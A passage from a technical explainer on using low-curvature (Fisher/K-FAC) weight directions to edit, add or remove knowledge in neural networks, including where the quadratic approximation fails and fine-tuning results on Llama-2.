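Projection can also move the parameters so far that the Fisher matrix no longer predicts the effect. In the product model at $(a,b)=(2,1)$, removing the component along the null direction $(2,-1)$ gives $(0.8,\,1.6)$. The product falls from 2 to 1.28, although the quadratic approximation predicts no change. The product is also 2 at $(20,\,0.1)$ and $(\sqrt2,\sqrt2)$, but the same procedure reduces it to 0.0002 at the first point and leaves it unchanged at the second. The recovery rank can therefore differ between parameter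 vectors that compute the same function. Editing one layer at a time avoids this problem, because the null direction combines weights from two layers.

Matveev and colleagues found similar errors in their student networks. The quadratic approximation overestimated the behavioural loss when they kept only a few directions, and underestimated it when they kept many directions in students wider than the teacher.

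### Adding new knowledge in weak directions

If weak directions barely affect what a model can already do, changing the weights along them may be a safe way to add something new. *CrispEdit* (2026) edits a language model's stored knowledge by projecting each gradient onto weak directions found with K-FAC. *CurvDelta* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead restricts the total weight change to the chosen subspace, because Adam's rescaling can move a projected gradient out of it.

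Under the K-FAC approximation, a change $\Delta W$ of length $|\Delta W|$ to one layer's weights within the allowed directions adds at most $\tfrac12\kappa|\Delta W|^2$ to the divergence from the original predictions, where $\kappa$ is the largest curvature among those directions. With $\kappa=0.0001$, a change of length 1 adds at most 0.00005, but one of length 100 may add 0.5. Low curvature therefore keeps the predictions close to the original only if the change is small enough.

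Xiao and colleagues trained Llama-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to solve mathematics problems. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its score on school problems from 0 to 59.3 per cent but lowered its average on three knowledge tests from 45.6 to 31.7. With the restriction, the scores were 58.4 and 41.8. Mixing general text into the training data did slightly better on both (61.2 and 42.5), but the restricted method did better when the new skill was writing code.

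A separate test on a smaller model compared removing chosen facts through changes in weak directions with doing so through changes in the same number of stiff or random directions. Changes in weak directions removed the facts more thoroughly and did less damage to the model's other abilities. But the measured divergence from the original model was much larger than the K-FAC estimate. Both rose with the learning rate, so the estimate was better at ranking settings than at predicting the damage.

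The protection also covers only what the chosen data contain. For the mathematics and code experiments, Xiao and colleagues estimated the curvature from 256 samples of general text. If none of these samples depends on a particular fact, overwriting that fact appears harmless. In the mathematics experiment, the restricted model's score on trivia questions fell from 64.4 to 58.7 per cent. Merullo and colleagues' results suggest that facts are vulnerable because recalling them without a source text depends heavily on weak directions.
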